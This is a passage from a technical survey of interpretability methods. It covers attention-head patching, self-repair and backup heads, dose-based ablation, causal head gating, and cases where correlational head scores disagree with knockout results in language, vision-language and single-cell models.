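Only the digit position affects the answer along this route, even though a probe can find $B^D$ and the quotients in the same stream. A donor with a different $N$ never changed the answer. It should have if the output positions used a quotient from the $D$ token, because the donor's quotient would be different.

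Redundancy is an unlikely explanation. If the network had combined a quotient from the $D$ token with a second copy from elsewhere, the conflicting values should have caused at least a few errors. Patching layer 1 alone, with donors that differed in $D$, made the network give the donor's answer 67.63% of the time. So layer 1 carries much of the information about $D$, but later layers contribute too.

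A separate search for the attention routes the networks need gave consistent results. Keeping about 28% of the possible connections between positions preserved 93.40% accuracy. In that reduced network, $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output positions along mostly separate routes and combine there. Darade and Thorat did not determine how the output positions calculate the answer, so the network may still divide and take remainders at that stage.

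The donor patches replace the keys and values of every head at once, so they don't identify which heads read the quotient. Patching one head's keys or values at a time would. The patches also measure only the effect on the answer. A head could respond to the quotient without affecting the answer, and this would still count as reading under the definition. Detecting it would require comparing the head's own output.

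### Three features in one query

In an older experiment, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*) studied the query of a single head, L10H0 of GPT-2 small (head 0 in layer 10). In sentences where John gives something to Mary, this head is one of several that copy the recipient's name to the output. They described each sentence by the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two came first. To get a feature for "the recipient is Mary", they averaged the head's query over all sentences with that recipient and subtracted the average over all sentences.

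All three properties were present in the query at the last token. Removing either the recipient's name or the repeated name from the query changed the difference between the two names' logits by about 0.5. The head therefore reads both names on its query side, and the answer depends on both. Removing features from the query itself avoids the problem of normalisation, but the experiment identifies only directions in the head's 64-dimensional query, not the residual stream directions they come from.

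SAEs misrepresented the same query. Makelov and colleagues trained them with many settings and found plenty of features for individual recipients but few for individual repeated names, although the two mattered about equally. The recipients' directions were slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, the SAEs found more features for the repeated names. Someone who tested only the features in the original SAEs would probably have missed that this head reads the repeated name.

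### Queries, keys and values in a vision-language model

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) patched queries, keys and values separately in Qwen3-VL-8B, an Alibaba model with 1,152 attention heads in its language part. Each image was a row of panels, each containing a shape and a letter. A typical question was "What is the letter inside the star?" They copied activations from a source run into a target run that had a different image and question. They arranged the panels so that each kind of information a patch might carry would lead to a different letter.

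They patched the heads one at a time on 200 pairs of runs and ranked them by how far each patch moved the answer towards the expected letter. They used another 100 pairs to decide how many heads to keep and 500 new pairs for the final results. The table gives the main results for two groups of heads. "Binding heads" act at the word for the shape and identify the panel that matches the question. "Gaze heads" act at the colon before the answer and retrieve the letter.

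| What the patch replaced | Result | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of 16 binding heads | Letter from the source's panel position | 85.9% |
| Queries of the top 8 heads for queries | Letter for the shape the source asked about | 81.0% |
| Image keys of the top 8 heads for keys | Letter for the source's arrangement of shapes | 83.1% |
| Image values of the binding heads | No change | 95.4% |
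| Queries of 32 gaze heads | Letter from the source's panel position | 74.0% |
| Image values of the gaze heads | Letter in the source's image at the target's panel position | 93.7% |

Most of the top heads for queries and for keys were also binding heads. Patching the outputs of 16 random heads from the same layers gave the expected letter in at most 0.1% of cases, and patching the queries of 32 random heads never did. The separate query and key patches show that the requested shape enters through queries and the arrangement of the image through keys, whereas an output patch alone would have shown only that the binding heads matter for finding the right panel.

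Gandikota and colleagues explain that the image values in the fourth row carry the panel's location, which was the same in both images, so replacing them changed nothing relevant. The result therefore doesn't show that the binding heads ignore image values. Patching can reveal that a head reads something only if that thing differs between the two runs. Subtracting a feature doesn't require such a difference, but the researcher must already have a direction for the feature.

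These patches replace whole queries, keys or values in groups of heads. They narrow down the kind of information each group reads but don't isolate a single feature in a single head. Gandikota and colleagues also found that blocking important heads can leave the answer unchanged. When they blocked the gaze heads' attention to the image, the model still gave the right letter in 88.2% of cases, because tokens between the shape word and the colon had also read the letter. Blocking both routes reduced accuracy to 2.6%.

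## When other components make up for a knockout

Knocking out a head may change nothing even if the head was contributing to the output, because later components may respond by making up for what was lost. Researchers call this *self-repair*.

We keep head A from the toy model, which reads the French feature $f$ and adds $2f$ to the score, and leave out head B. We then add a new head C (not the one described earlier) after A. It also adds $2f$, but only when A adds nothing. On a French text, where $f = 1$, the results are as follows.

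| Removed | Output of A | Output of C | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | – |
| Head A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Head C | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads A and C | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The feature, from the whole stream | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If you tested the heads one at a time, you would conclude that neither matters, even though A produces the entire score in a normal run. A's direct effect is 2, but its total effect is 0. The last row is a warning sign. If removing a feature from the whole stream does damage but no single knockout does, one component reads the feature and another can make up for it when the first is knocked out.

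Single-input removal still identifies A if we measure A's own output, which falls from 2 to 0. The model's answer doesn't change, because C makes up for the change.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first encountered this problem in the name-completion task, where GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the task to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this information to the queries of three "name movers" (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0), which attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

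As a check, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with means from similar sentences with three unrelated names. The difference between the two names' logits fell by only 5%. To find out why, they kept the name movers knocked out and measured the other heads' direct effects again with *path patching*, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. Here they chose the route straight to the logits. Several heads that had mattered little now had large direct effects, and they called the top eight *backup name movers*. Before the knockout, four had behaved much like name movers, while the other four had attended to the names in different ways.

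*Conditional Co-Ablation* has since measured this compensation on its own set of prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backups were already contributing 0.57 directly before the removal, and their contribution rose to 1.68 after it. Removing all 11 heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

To test whether the rise in the backups' output is what preserves the answer, *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from a normal run, so that they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing eight random heads instead lowered it by 0.27 on average, but the drop varied a lot between runs, so the result for the backups isn't decisive on its own. Freezing the eight heads that the paper's own method selected lowered it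 by 0.90, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Whole layers, then single heads

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might lead the network to learn backups. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, which DeepMind trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

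"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" used resample ablation on one layer at a time, with 1,209 factual prompts. On one prompt, when attention layer 18 was knocked out, attention layer 20 raised the score of the model's preferred answer more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Many late MLP layers also compensated, by lowering the leading answer's score less than they do in a normal run.

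Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers, so a knockout there would show only about a third of the layer's direct effect. This explains much of the mismatch between direct and total effects, but not the mismatch at early layers, which have large total effects and almost no direct ones.

Whole layers are large things to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore knocked out single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B and repeating the experiment in several other models. They defined

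$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where their direct effect was strongest. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that we can infer little about any one case from an average. The model sometimes did better with the head knocked out.

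Part of the effect involves no other head or neuron at all. Removing a head usually shortens the final stream, so normalisation magnifies what is left, as it does after the removal of a feature. If the divisor falls from $S$ to $S'$ and nothing else responds,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Knocking out the head then changes the logit by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$ instead of $-0.5$, because the 2% change in length offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

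Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They had to cap extreme values to get a usable average and treat the number as a rough indication. The effect of normalisation also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head of Pythia-160M, the normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of the tested tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation.

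They also identified which individual neurons produced the MLP layers' response. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to that output by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer often made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect. But the neurons responsible changed with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

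### Spare parts or constant opposition

A neuron like this was already subtracting before the knockout, which only removed what it was subtracting from, so it is not a backup that switches on when another component is lost. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general works this way.

Their argument rests on changing a component by degrees instead of deleting it. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the verdict. Let $a$ be such a neuron's activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Setting the activation to $v$ gives a *dose*

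$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}$$

which is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the neuron no longer favours either answer, and −1 when it has the opposite statement's value.

Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is well past full reversal, and +2 on the false one, which strengthens the normal signal. Zero ablation therefore makes both statements look more false instead of removing this neuron's information about the answer.

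Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later neuron or direction $r$ contributed to the right verdict at each dose, and fitted a line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The contribution of a component that switches on only after a failure would stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so their contribution grew steadily as the main signal weakened. The researchers call these components *counterweights*. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at ±½ fairly well. In GPT-2 small's name-completion task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

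This is good evidence that much of what looks like emergency repair is an ordinary response to a changed input, but it doesn't yet show that all self-repair works this way. The true-or-false results come from one task, and the researchers chose components whose output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth. A gentle curve would also have passed the test at ±½.

They attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures may not conflict, because deleting a head shortens the residual stream, but swapping a neuron's value between two similar statements doesn't necessarily do so.

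Layers often oppose each other even without a knockout. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between their outputs. The correction was larger when the previous layer's output was larger, so knocking out a layer should leave the next one with less to undo.

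This can't explain the backup name movers, because GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern. The pattern was also strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, whereas Rushing and Nanda found self-repair mostly in later layers.

Suppose head D is a counterweight that subtracts 0.7 times whatever head A writes. Knocking out A changes D's output, but D reads A's output and not the French feature, so it doesn't belong on a map of that feature's readers. Knocking out D alone raises the score by 1.4, whereas knocking out the backup head C alone leaves it unchanged. A knockout that raises the score is therefore a reason to look for a counterweight.

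### A signal spread over many heads

Single knockouts can also fail because each head's effect is too small to notice, even when no head makes up for another. If 20 heads each add $0.1f$ to the score, removing one lowers the score by $0.1f$, and removing five lowers it by $0.5f$.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) got an ambiguous result of this kind in *Steering Awareness*. They trained models to report when someone had added a vector for a concept, such as "anger", to the residual stream. In Gemma 2 9B, they then knocked out the five most important heads in each layer after the injection, one layer at a time. Each knockout changed the detection rate by less than 3%.

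In the main text, they take this as evidence that detection is distributed across the network rather than done by a small group of heads. In an appendix, they describe it as consistent with self-repair, and the knockout results fit either explanation.

Their other results favour a spread-out signal. The trace of the injected vector turned gradually towards a common "detection" direction between layers 28 and 41, with no jump at any layer. They also froze attention outputs at their values without the injection. For "anger", the model's probability of reporting a detection fell from 0.72 to 0.54 with layers 29–30 frozen, 0.48 with layers 29–37 frozen, and 0.39 with layers 29–41 frozen. Without injection, it was 0.35. The results for "love" were similar, but for "fear" the probability rose slightly when they froze the first two layers. Freezing a run of layers also disables any backups inside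 it, so this experiment can't exclude self-repair.

Knocking out all 65 heads at once would help to separate the two explanations. There are 13 layers after the injection, so the separate effects add up to less than 39 percentage points. If detection fell by roughly the sum of the separate effects, a thinly spread signal would be the better explanation. A much larger fall would suggest that some heads had been compensating for others. Like accuracy, the detection rate can stay the same even when the probability of reporting a detection changes.

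A large joint effect can also occur without self-repair. Two heads may each supply enough input to switch on a later neuron. Removing one then leaves the neuron on, while removing both turns it off, even though neither head responds to the other's removal. To establish self-repair, we also need to show that another component's contribution changes after the knockout and that preventing this change increases the damage.

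The joint effect of removing two components should also be compared with the sum of their separate effects, because simple addition would make it larger than either one. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed two heads in the third layer of Pythia-14M, a very small model, through training. At step 2,000, removing both heads disturbed that layer's representations much more than removing either one. The two effects may simply have added up, and neither head could have responded to the other's removal, because heads in the same layer run in parallel. By the end of training, removing one of the two did nearly as much damage as removing both.

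### Measuring around the repair

The remedy that takes the least compute is to measure each head's direct effect on the logits. We can estimate this for every head from one normal run by multiplying the head's output by the unembedding matrix, with the final normalisation held fixed. In the toy model, this method finds head A but misses C. It also misses every head that works through other components. In the name-completion circuit, Wang and colleagues found the heads that influence the name movers' queries only when they ran path patching again with those queries as the target. Each new target requires another run for every head.

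We can also let the effects of the knockout spread through the model while freezing the components we suspect of compensating. If we freeze C at its normal output of 0, removing A causes a drop of 2, as it should. Freezing every later component gives the direct effect again, so the method is most informative when we freeze only a few. But it combines frozen outputs from a normal run with a stream changed by the knockout, and this combination may never have occurred in training.

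A milder step is to freeze only the normalisation factors, which Rushing and Nanda suggest along with avoiding zero ablation. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* froze these factors in GPT-2 small, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance, while the apparent increase in other heads largely disappeared. So normalisation does not explain most of the backup heads' increase.

### Knocking out groups

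Group knockouts can reveal backups directly. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still complete names after they removed any single MLP layer other than the first, but not after they removed all of those layers together.

The difficulty is choosing the groups. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and a model with 5,120 heads has about 13 million pairs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids this search by starting from a set $\mathcal S$ of heads already known to matter. It scores every other head $u$ by

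$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal E(u \text{ removed after } \mathcal S) - \mathcal E(u \text{ removed alone})$$

where $\mathcal E$ measures how much removing $u$ changes the model's predictions. A head that matters equally in both situations scores zero, and a dormant backup scores high. With the three name movers as $\mathcal S$, this takes 284 runs over the chosen prompts.

The score separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The AUC was only 0.40 when the researchers repeated the test with 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth and for the damage their removal caused. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

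Results were weaker for other circuits. Across 12 tests in GPT-2 small, the average rank correlation between the score and each head's share of the repair was only 0.12. The method also requires finding the main heads first, and single knockouts may miss them.

### Learning a gate for every head

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, test all the heads at once. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1, leave the model's weights unchanged, and adjust the gates by gradient descent to minimise

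$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term rewards correct predictions of the text $y$ that should follow prompt $x$. In the second term, $\sigma^{-1}$ is a clipped inverse sigmoid, which increases with the gate. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the dose.) After a first fit with $\lambda = 0$, they fit the gates once with a small positive $\lambda$, which pushes them open, and once with a small negative $\lambda$, which pushes them shut. They then compare these two fits to assign each head a role.

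| Role | Gate when pushed open | Gate when pushed shut | Expected effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | Open | Open | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Shut | Shut | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | Open | Shut | No change |

In the toy model, the fit that pushes gates shut has to keep only one of heads A and C. It may keep A in one run and C in another, so each head would be classed as facilitating in some runs and irrelevant in the rest. Comparing several runs can therefore show a redundancy that knocking out one head at a time misses.

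Nam and colleagues saw this kind of variation in four Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On average across the models and three kinds of task, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one of ten runs, but very few kept the same role in all ten. On syntax tasks, at most 1.5% of a model's heads were always facilitating, compared with 18–38% on mathematics. They conclude that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task.

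Redundancy is a reasonable explanation, but unstable fitting would also make roles vary. A criterion that 84% of heads can meet is too loose to select candidates. It would be better to select heads that facilitate in a large share of the runs, then test them by knocking them out in pairs or groups.

Fitting the gates takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. But closing a gate is a zero ablation, with the usual drawbacks. The roles are also defined for a task, not a feature. Nam and colleagues narrow the roles down with a contrastive version, which looks for gates that preserve one form of a task and destroy another. In one test, the gates lowered a model's accuracy at forming plurals only from 98% to 92% when it worked from examples, but from 98% to 0% when it worked from written instructions. Someone looking for components that read a feature could try the same method with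 texts that differ only in that feature, though it would have the same limits as any other knockout.

### Readers that are silent in a normal run

Self-repair also complicates single-input removal. In a normal run, head C is inactive because A is active. Subtracting the French feature from C's input leaves A's output in place, so C stays inactive and appears not to read the feature. If we knock out A first, C outputs 2, and subtracting the feature from C's input reduces that to 0. Whether C reads the feature depends on the state of the rest of the model, so researchers should record that state when they map a feature's readers.

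Real backup heads seem to behave somewhat like this. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began copying names too. They also copy names in some ordinary text without any knockout. This suggests that both groups respond to similar information, and something written to the stream between the two normally suppresses the backups. But the experiment replaced the whole stream, so it doesn't identify the feature. To find it, a researcher could record the stream once with the name movers removed, then subtract one candidate feature at a time from each backup's input.

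## When correlation and knockouts disagree

Self-repair is one of several reasons why knocking out a head that correlates well with a feature can change nothing. The head may read something that merely accompanies the feature, as head B does in the toy model. It may read the feature while the answer depends on other heads. Or the experiment may measure something that the knockout could not have changed. In each of the three cases below, a plausible correlational score identified certain heads, but removing them had much less effect than expected from the score.

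### Heads that resemble a human brain

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* uses electrode recordings of brain activity from people completing patterns. Each person saw seven icons in one of eight arrangements, such as AAABAAA, and picked the eighth icon (here B). The researchers averaged the signal from the front of the head for each arrangement, then calculated how much the averages differed between each pair of arrangements. The resulting 28 numbers are the human side of the comparison.

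The researchers gave text versions of the patterns to 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. A head's *brain score* is the rank correlation between the 28 human differences and the matching differences between the head's average outputs. Its *patching score* estimates the head's causal effect. To compute it, they scrambled each prompt to destroy the pattern, inserted the head's average output from intact prompts, and estimated how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

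The two scores were almost uncorrelated across heads, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.017 and didn't exceed 0.077 in any model. The researchers then ranked the heads by each score, zeroed them from the highest down, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing the same number of random heads. They also tried a *concept score*, which is high if a head's outputs group prompts by their abstract pattern, regardless of language or format.

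| Heads removed in order of | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The patching score had an advantage because it selects heads for their effect on the answer, which is also what the knockouts measure. The advantage was only partial, since the scores came from open-ended questions and the knockouts used multiple-choice ones. But the 30-point gap mainly shows that a brain score is a poor substitute for a causal score. Over the first 30% of heads removed, brain-like heads still mattered more than random heads in 15 of the 17 models, so the gap doesn't show that they are unusually unimportant.

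The brain scores are also noisy, which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything else. If the 28 numbers were independent, about 20 of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B would score above 0.5 by chance, and they aren't even independent, because each arrangement appears in seven pairs. Repeating the ranking with the human arrangements shuffled would show how much of the 12.8 points depends on the brain data.

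#### Looking in the same place as people

To see what the brain-like heads do, the researchers grouped the 20 highest-scoring heads in Llama-3.1-70B by where they attend. Nine attended more to the symbol that occurs only once in the sequence, and seven attended more to repeated symbols. They called these *novelty heads* and *repetition heads*, then looked for heads with similar attention patterns in every model.

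Novelty heads' attention correlated with the time people spent looking at each position. The correlation averaged 0.37 and was positive in all 17 models. Yet removing these heads did less damage than removing random heads over most of the range of numbers removed. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads usually lowered it to below 50%.

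In five of the eight arrangements, the symbol that occurs once is also the right answer, and most of the agreement with human gaze came from those five. The heads with the highest patching scores also attended to that symbol in those arrangements. So heads that affect the answer and heads that apparently don't can attend to the same token, like the two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" in Gema and colleagues' example.

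The novelty heads may not be idle, however. The random controls matched them in number but not by layer. In a follow-up on the same model, removing 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers as 130 repetition heads lowered accuracy by 15 points, while removing the repetition heads lowered it by 5.5. In the main experiment, the repetition heads had mattered more. The position of the heads in the network may therefore explain much of the original result, and the paper lists layer-matched controls as future work.

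#### A pattern that survives the knockout

Across all heads in Llama-3.1-70B, a head's similarity to the repetition profile had a rank correlation of 0.45 with its concept score, and the typical repetition head is a few layers before the typical concept head. One possible explanation is that repetition heads compute the abstract pattern and pass it on.

The researchers tested this by zeroing the 130 repetition heads and examining the outputs of 73 concept heads, all from layer 34 onwards. A classifier trained on normal outputs still identified the pattern on every trial. A classifier could score perfectly despite partial damage, so they also measured how similarly those heads arrange the prompts in two question formats. The similarity rose slightly, from 0.401 to 0.427. When they zeroed the 130 layer-matched novelty heads instead, it fell by 0.060.

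The concept heads can evidently represent the pattern without the repetition heads. Most likely both groups respond to information already in the residual stream, which would make them correlate without either reading the other's output. Other heads might also have compensated for the missing ones after the knockout. Comparing the remaining heads' outputs before and after the knockout would help distinguish these explanations.

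The most likely explanation for the brain-like heads in general is that the score measures which patterns can be told apart from a head's output, and this is possible for many heads that the answer doesn't depend on. For much the same reason, Darade and Thorat's probes found quotients that the model didn't use in its answer. The heads may still read repeated or novel symbols. Their attention changes with the arrangement, so they probably read something about it, but testing that would require changing one feature in one head's input.

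### Heads that match known gene regulation

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells instead of text. Each gene is a token, and the genes appear in order of how active they are. Some researchers take strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

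Kendiukhov ranked the 324 heads in the tested version of the model by how well their attention weights picked out the gene pairs in TRRUST, a database of known gene regulation. The top five had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.75, compared with an average of 0.58.

The knockouts used data from experiments in which biologists turned down one gene at a time in human leukaemia cells. For 280 such genes, Kendiukhov measured how well scores from the model's attention predicted which other genes would change in activity.

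| Removed | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.704 |
| Top 5 or top 10 heads | 0.704 |
| Top 20 heads | 0.703 |
| Top 50 heads | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| All 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.704 |
| MLP layers 13 to 15 | 0.704 |
| MLP layer 8 | 0.699 |

Removing top-ranked heads never caused a statistically significant loss, while removing 20 random heads did. Kendiukhov attributes this to distributed redundancy, meaning that the model spreads the relevant information over so many components that removing any small group has little effect.

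#### Testing the redundancy explanation

Kendiukhov also measured the change in the model's output directly. Making the top-ranked heads attend equally to every gene changed the logits 23 times as much as doing the same to random heads. This is evidence that the interventions worked, as Kendiukhov says, but it is also hard to reconcile with redundancy. If other components had made up for these heads, the output should hardly have changed.

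The published numbers fit a simpler explanation. The AUC with nothing removed, 0.704, matches the figure Kendiukhov reports for layer 13's attention weights. If the knockout experiment also scored layer 13's attention, removing anything after it could not have changed the result. Removing all the heads in layer 14, MLP layer 15, or MLP layers 13 to 15 changed the AUC by 0.0000 each time. Redundancy would normally leave small changes, but we'd expect an exact zero if the measured quantity didn't depend on the removed components. Removing MLP layer 8, which comes before layer 13, did lower the AUC.

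This would also explain how the top-ranked heads can strongly affect the logits without affecting the AUC. Attention in later layers matched TRRUST better, so many of these heads are probably in later layers. All this is inferred from the results rather than reported by Kendiukhov. The analysis code is public, so anyone could check which layer's attention the experiment scored.

Another problem is that a method can score well on the test with almost no information about regulation. A gene whose activity varies a lot is likely to change after almost any intervention, and ranking genes by their variance alone gives an AUC of 0.881. A classifier that used three simple properties of each gene reached 0.895, and adding the attention scores lowered this by 0.0004. If attention reaches 0.704 mostly by reflecting such properties, removing a head's information about regulation would barely change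 the result.

The same properties may have influenced the original ranking of the heads. When Kendiukhov controlled for gene activity, attention in layer 13 lost about 76% of its above-chance match with TRRUST, although 97% remained in a separate analysis of all the layers. If the estimate of the larger loss is right, a head could rank near the top because it tracks how active genes are.

The comparison with random heads is also weak. Removing 20 random heads lowered the AUC by 0.007, but removing 50 lowered it by only 0.0002. The larger drop probably depended on which 20 heads were chosen, so it isn't good evidence that the top-ranked heads matter less than random ones.

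Redundancy may still exist in models of this kind. In a separate experiment on scGPT, another single-cell model, the effects of individual components did not add up to the total effect in 10 of 16 comparisons. This shows that the components interact, but not whether some can compensate for the loss of others. Testing Geneformer for redundancy would require measuring the model's own predictions and checking whether removing the top heads together with other heads harms them more than the sum of the effects of removing each separately.

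The null result therefore most likely arose because the measurement couldn't register most of the heads in question. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control, a case where the experiment correctly detects regulation known to be there. Such a control would have exposed this problem if it exists. The finding that attention adds nothing to simple gene properties still stands because it doesn't depend on the knockouts.

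### Induction heads and function vector heads

In the third case, correlation and knockouts agreed at first, but a later study changed the conclusion. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic attributed it to induction heads, the heads that continue repeated text. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) recount in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that the initial evidence came from small attention-only models. Induction heads appeared during training when in-context learning improved, and removing them made it worse.

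Other researchers later found heads whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task in the prompt, such as giving a word's antonym. Adding this representation, called a *function vector*, to the model's activations can make it perform the task on a prompt without useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

For induction, they used the usual induction score, measured on repeated sequences of random tokens. For function vectors, they took prompts $\tilde p$ that contained ten examples with the answers shuffled. If $y$ is the right answer to the final question and $\bar u_h$ is head $h$'s average output on intact prompts for the same task, the head's score is

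$$S_h = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; u_h \to \bar u_h) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

which is the amount by which the head's usual output restores the right answer.

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction and function vector scores, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are clearly related. In most models, the typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked about as high on the function vector score. Heads selected by one score would therefore also show some of the other behaviour.

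#### Separating the two groups

Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of heads with their averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, which fits the original account. Removing function vector heads lowered it even more, especially in the larger models.

The researchers then repeated the knockouts without overlap between the groups. When they removed induction heads, they spared the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. Most of the apparent effect of induction heads had come from heads that were also function vector heads. This method is similar to a partial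 correlation, but it holds the other variable fixed through the choice of which heads to remove.

The function vector score has the same advantage as the patching score in the brain study, because it measures causal effect on this kind of task, while an induction score only describes attention to random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for choosing heads and for testing them, which prevents overfitting but doesn't remove this advantage. Their stronger evidence is that induction heads did no better than random ones, since that comparison uses the function vector score only to decide which heads to leave intact.

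#### Two measures with one name

The original research also measured in-context learning differently, by comparing the model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. A model that uses context well should predict the later token better. Yin and Steinhardt call this measure the *token-loss difference* and applied it to the same knockouts. By this measure, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

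The two sets of results therefore measure different abilities. A long text contains many names and phrases that recur, and copying them lowers the loss on late tokens. Copying isn't enough when the model has to work out from ten examples that the task is to give antonyms, because the right answer usually isn't in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the main reason their conclusion differs from earlier ones. Model size also matters, since in the smallest model both kinds of heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy.

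The timing in training still suggests that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, just as few-shot accuracy began to rise. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of them had started out as induction heads, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads help the model develop function vector heads. If so, the correlation in time and the knockouts could both be right, because a knockout in the finished model can't show what mattered earlier. Removing induction heads during training would test this idea.

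#### Training a model to copy

If induction heads cause few-shot learning, a model with more of them should be better at it. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to create more by mixing short copying exercises into the training text. Each exercise was a sequence of 20 random tokens, repeated once. The exercises were frequent at first and faded out by the end of training. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, some with the exercises and some on natural text alone. Models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

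Adding the exercises to training did not improve few-shot learning. On standard benchmarks, models trained with and without them scored about the same, and on 19 function-style tasks the largest model did best when trained on natural text alone. Sabry and Belz then knocked out either the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer or the same number of random heads. The table gives the relative change in average accuracy on the function-style tasks.

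| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads | Natural text: random heads | With exercises: induction heads | With exercises: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Sabry and Belz conclude that training can produce a mechanism without making the model depend on it. In their account, natural text produces a few essential induction heads, while the exercises produce more heads that can substitute for each other.

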